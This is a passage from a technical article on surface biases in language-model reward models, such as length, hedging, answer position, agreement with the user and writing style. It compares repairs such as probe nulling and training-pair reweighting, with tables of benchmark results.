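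Penalizing the mutual information between reward and response length is a more general method, but it is harder to do because mutual information is difficult to estimate from a batch, and developers usually have to train an additional network to estimate it. Predicting preferences also conflicts with ignoring length whenever length carries real information about quality, so a stronger penalty makes the model lose more useful signal.

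### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also tested a fix that needs no retraining. They audited five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They checked whether the models' scores depended on an answer's length, expressions of uncertainty, position in a list, agreement with the user, or similarity to the writing styles of particular language models.

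Their repair is called probe nulling. To find a direction for verbosity, they collect the model's final hidden states for verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the probe p. They then replace each hidden state h with

h − α(p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p when α is 1.

If the reward is u · h, the edit changes it by −α(p · h)(u · p). Suppose u · p is 0.5, and p · h is 4 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. Verbosity then adds 2 points to the verbose answer's score and 0.5 to the concise answer's, and the edit with α = 1 removes both contributions. If the reward model's final layer is linear, replacing u with u − α(u · p)p gives the same result, so the edited model needs no extra computation to run.

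To test the length preference, Fein and colleagues gave the reward models school-level mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after the edit |
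|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model, DeBERTa, favours long answers, and the four newer ones penalise them. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove length bias from the newer models' training data went too far. The edit narrowed the gap between accuracy on verbose and concise answers for all five models, but it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers to about chance. DeBERTa couldn't recognise correct mathematics before the edit, and removing its preference for length didn't change that.

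The edit also removed most of the penalty for hedging. Before it, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The edited models usually scored the direct version of an answer higher when they ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version higher when they didn't.

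The reward models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on where the correct option appeared, and this position bias fell less consistently across models. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. It fell by at most 3 points for the other models, and for one it didn't fall.

The strength of the edit also matters. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. A partial edit (α = 0.5) left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. This model's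 confidence preferences already tracked correctness to some extent, and the full edit removed useful information along with any bias.

General accuracy hardly changed. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any edit and 69.3% with the length edit. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues call the edited models' accuracy non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is generous for models that already score close together.

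When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the length edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Reducing a measured bias in a good reward model may therefore make little difference to the answers it selects, at least when the answers come from one small language model and vary little in style.

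### Preferences that resist a linear edit

Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The reward models preferred to agree with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases where they could otherwise get the question right. Nulling an agreement direction often also reduced helpful agreement, where a correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer on a question it had got wrong by itself. For the larger Skywork Qwen model on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

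The hidden states help explain this. Linear classifiers trained on them to separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. If a model represents both kinds of agreement nearly the same way, an edit that removes one also removes the other. To distinguish them, the model would have to check whether the user is correct.

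Fein and colleagues also place sensitivity to model style in this group. They measured how much more probable a completion was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Some of these higher scores may be deserved, since text that is probable under a capable model could also be better.

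The evidence that style is too complex for a linear edit is weaker than the evidence that agreement is. Linear classifiers detected style with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85, but removing one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.53 in four of the five models and 0.62 in the fifth. For hedging, which Fein and colleagues count as simple, the AUCs after removal were 0.52 to 0.56. A linear edit might therefore reduce style preferences more than they expect, although style could still affect the reward even if a linear classifier can't detect it.

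### Removing a shortcut or installing the opposite one

*Patterning in Practice* is useful for telling removal from reversal because it reports accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs for several kinds of task. Wang and colleagues start with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They sample slightly altered copies of the model that still fit the training data, and record each copy's loss on the RM-Bench pairs and on the training pairs. The estimated effect of giving one training pair more weight is

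−Cov(loss on an RM-Bench group, loss on the training pair − average training loss).

If copies of the model that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on Hard pairs, the pair's estimated effect on the Hard loss is negative, so giving it more weight should lower that loss. Wang and colleagues then specify a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs, calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should produce this, and train a new model. If a pair's new weight is negative, they swap its labels. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, and each new set of weights requires a full retraining.

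As a comparison, they trained a model with weights based only on the difference in word counts. These results come from single training runs:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 45.6 | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 19.7 | 72.5% |
| Length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | −25.7 | 64.6% |

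Over five runs, patterning changed the averages from 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% to 73.6%, 69.1% and 56.6%.

Accuracy on Easy can drop even if the model judges content as well as before. If style stopped affecting the score and nothing else changed, accuracy should be about 70% on all three sets, as it is on Normal pairs. A perfect repair would therefore lose around 17 points on Easy and gain around 28 on Hard. Patterning made more than half of this correction. The length weights overcorrected, so the model now does better when the worse response is the more elaborate one. This model would rank first if only Hard accuracy were considered.

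The length comparison's formula gives a pair a negative weight, which reverses its label, when the chosen response's length advantage is between about 0.4 and 1 standard deviations above average. It leaves pairs more than one standard deviation from the average unchanged. Many of the changes therefore train the model directly to prefer a shorter, rejected response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler length weighting might do better, so the result is evidence about overcorrecting for length and doesn't show whether balancing by length can work.

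Patterning itself overshot on one kind of prompt. The next table gives five-run averages.

| Type of prompt | Easy minus Hard, before | Easy minus Hard, after | Normal, before | Normal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 60.6% | 58.4% |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 21.4 | −36.9 | 92.2% | 75.4% |

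One set of weights removed the style preference for chat, had no effect on it for code and reversed it for harmless requests such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Length is largely a legitimate signal for these harmless requests, because the right response is an answer, which is usually longer than a refusal.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had negative weights, which reversed the preference. The new model was therefore trained to favour a refusal over an answer in more than 500 pairs. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless prompts in one safety dataset.

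Setting the weights of these pairs back to 1 undid most of the harm. Normal accuracy on the harmless requests recovered to 87.7%, and the difference between Easy and Hard shrank from −36.9 to −9.8. Overall Hard accuracy stayed at 57%, so protecting the legitimate signal did not hurt the rest of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also tried separate targets for each type of prompt. This nearly eliminated the losses on harmless requests, but the gain on Hard was smaller (10.2 points instead of 14.2) and the loss on RewardBench 2 was larger (4.3 instead of 1.4).

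Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, which favours their method. RewardBench 2 is a partial check, since they consulted it when choosing their settings. Without any new estimates, the weights also raised Hard accuracy on other models, by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, though only by 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. This is better evidence that the weights capture something about the data.

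A reward model can also have opposite preferences on different tests. On RM-Bench, the Skywork V2 Llama model scores 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard, so it still slightly favors elaborate style. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, the same model became less accurate when correct mathematics answers were longer. A further correction against length might reduce the preference for elaborate style but make the model even less accurate on those longer mathematics answers.

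### Matching the repair to the signal

How to fix a reward model's preference for certain words should depend on whether people would still want that preference if they saw it stated as a rule, and for which prompts they would want it.

| Signal | Repair to try | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanted under any ordinary prompt, such as the position of an option in a list | Balance the pairs, penalise the feature or null its direction | Edited pairs that differ only in the feature |
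| Wanted for some prompts, such as length, lists or refusals | Add pairs in which the prompt reverses the preference, and set weights separately for each type of prompt | Mirrored pairs, and Easy and Hard accuracy by type of prompt |
| Stands in for something the model can't judge, such as length for correct mathematics | Start from a stronger base model or collect better labels | Accuracy on pairs matched for the feature |
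| Identifies which model wrote the text | Collect pairs in which one model wrote both completions | Accuracy on pairs from models left out of training |

Removing a feature everywhere is wrong for the signals in the second row. A reward model that ignores length would score one word and a paragraph the same, even when the user asks for one word. Mirrored pairs make the instruction useful for predicting preferences, while balancing only stops length from being useful.

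The repairs also differ in how much the auditor must know beforehand. Nulling, PRISM and balancing by a single feature need someone to name the shortcut. Patterning needs a benchmark that exposes the shortcut. Borrowed completions, and Mao and colleagues' selection of pairs with small prompt-free gaps, need neither, but they affect everything that doesn't depend on the prompt, including courtesy and factual accuracy. An auditor who uses them should check that the model still prefers a polite, accurate reply to a rude or false one.

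Surface features tend to occur together, so a repair aimed at one of them may redirect the bias to another, as Fein and colleagues warn. If long answers also contain more lists, a model that can no longer reward length may start to reward lists more. Refitting the word-count classifier to the repaired model's choices, instead of the human labels, takes little compute and can help show whether this has happened. Words whose weights have grown since the repair are the next ones to test with edited pairs.
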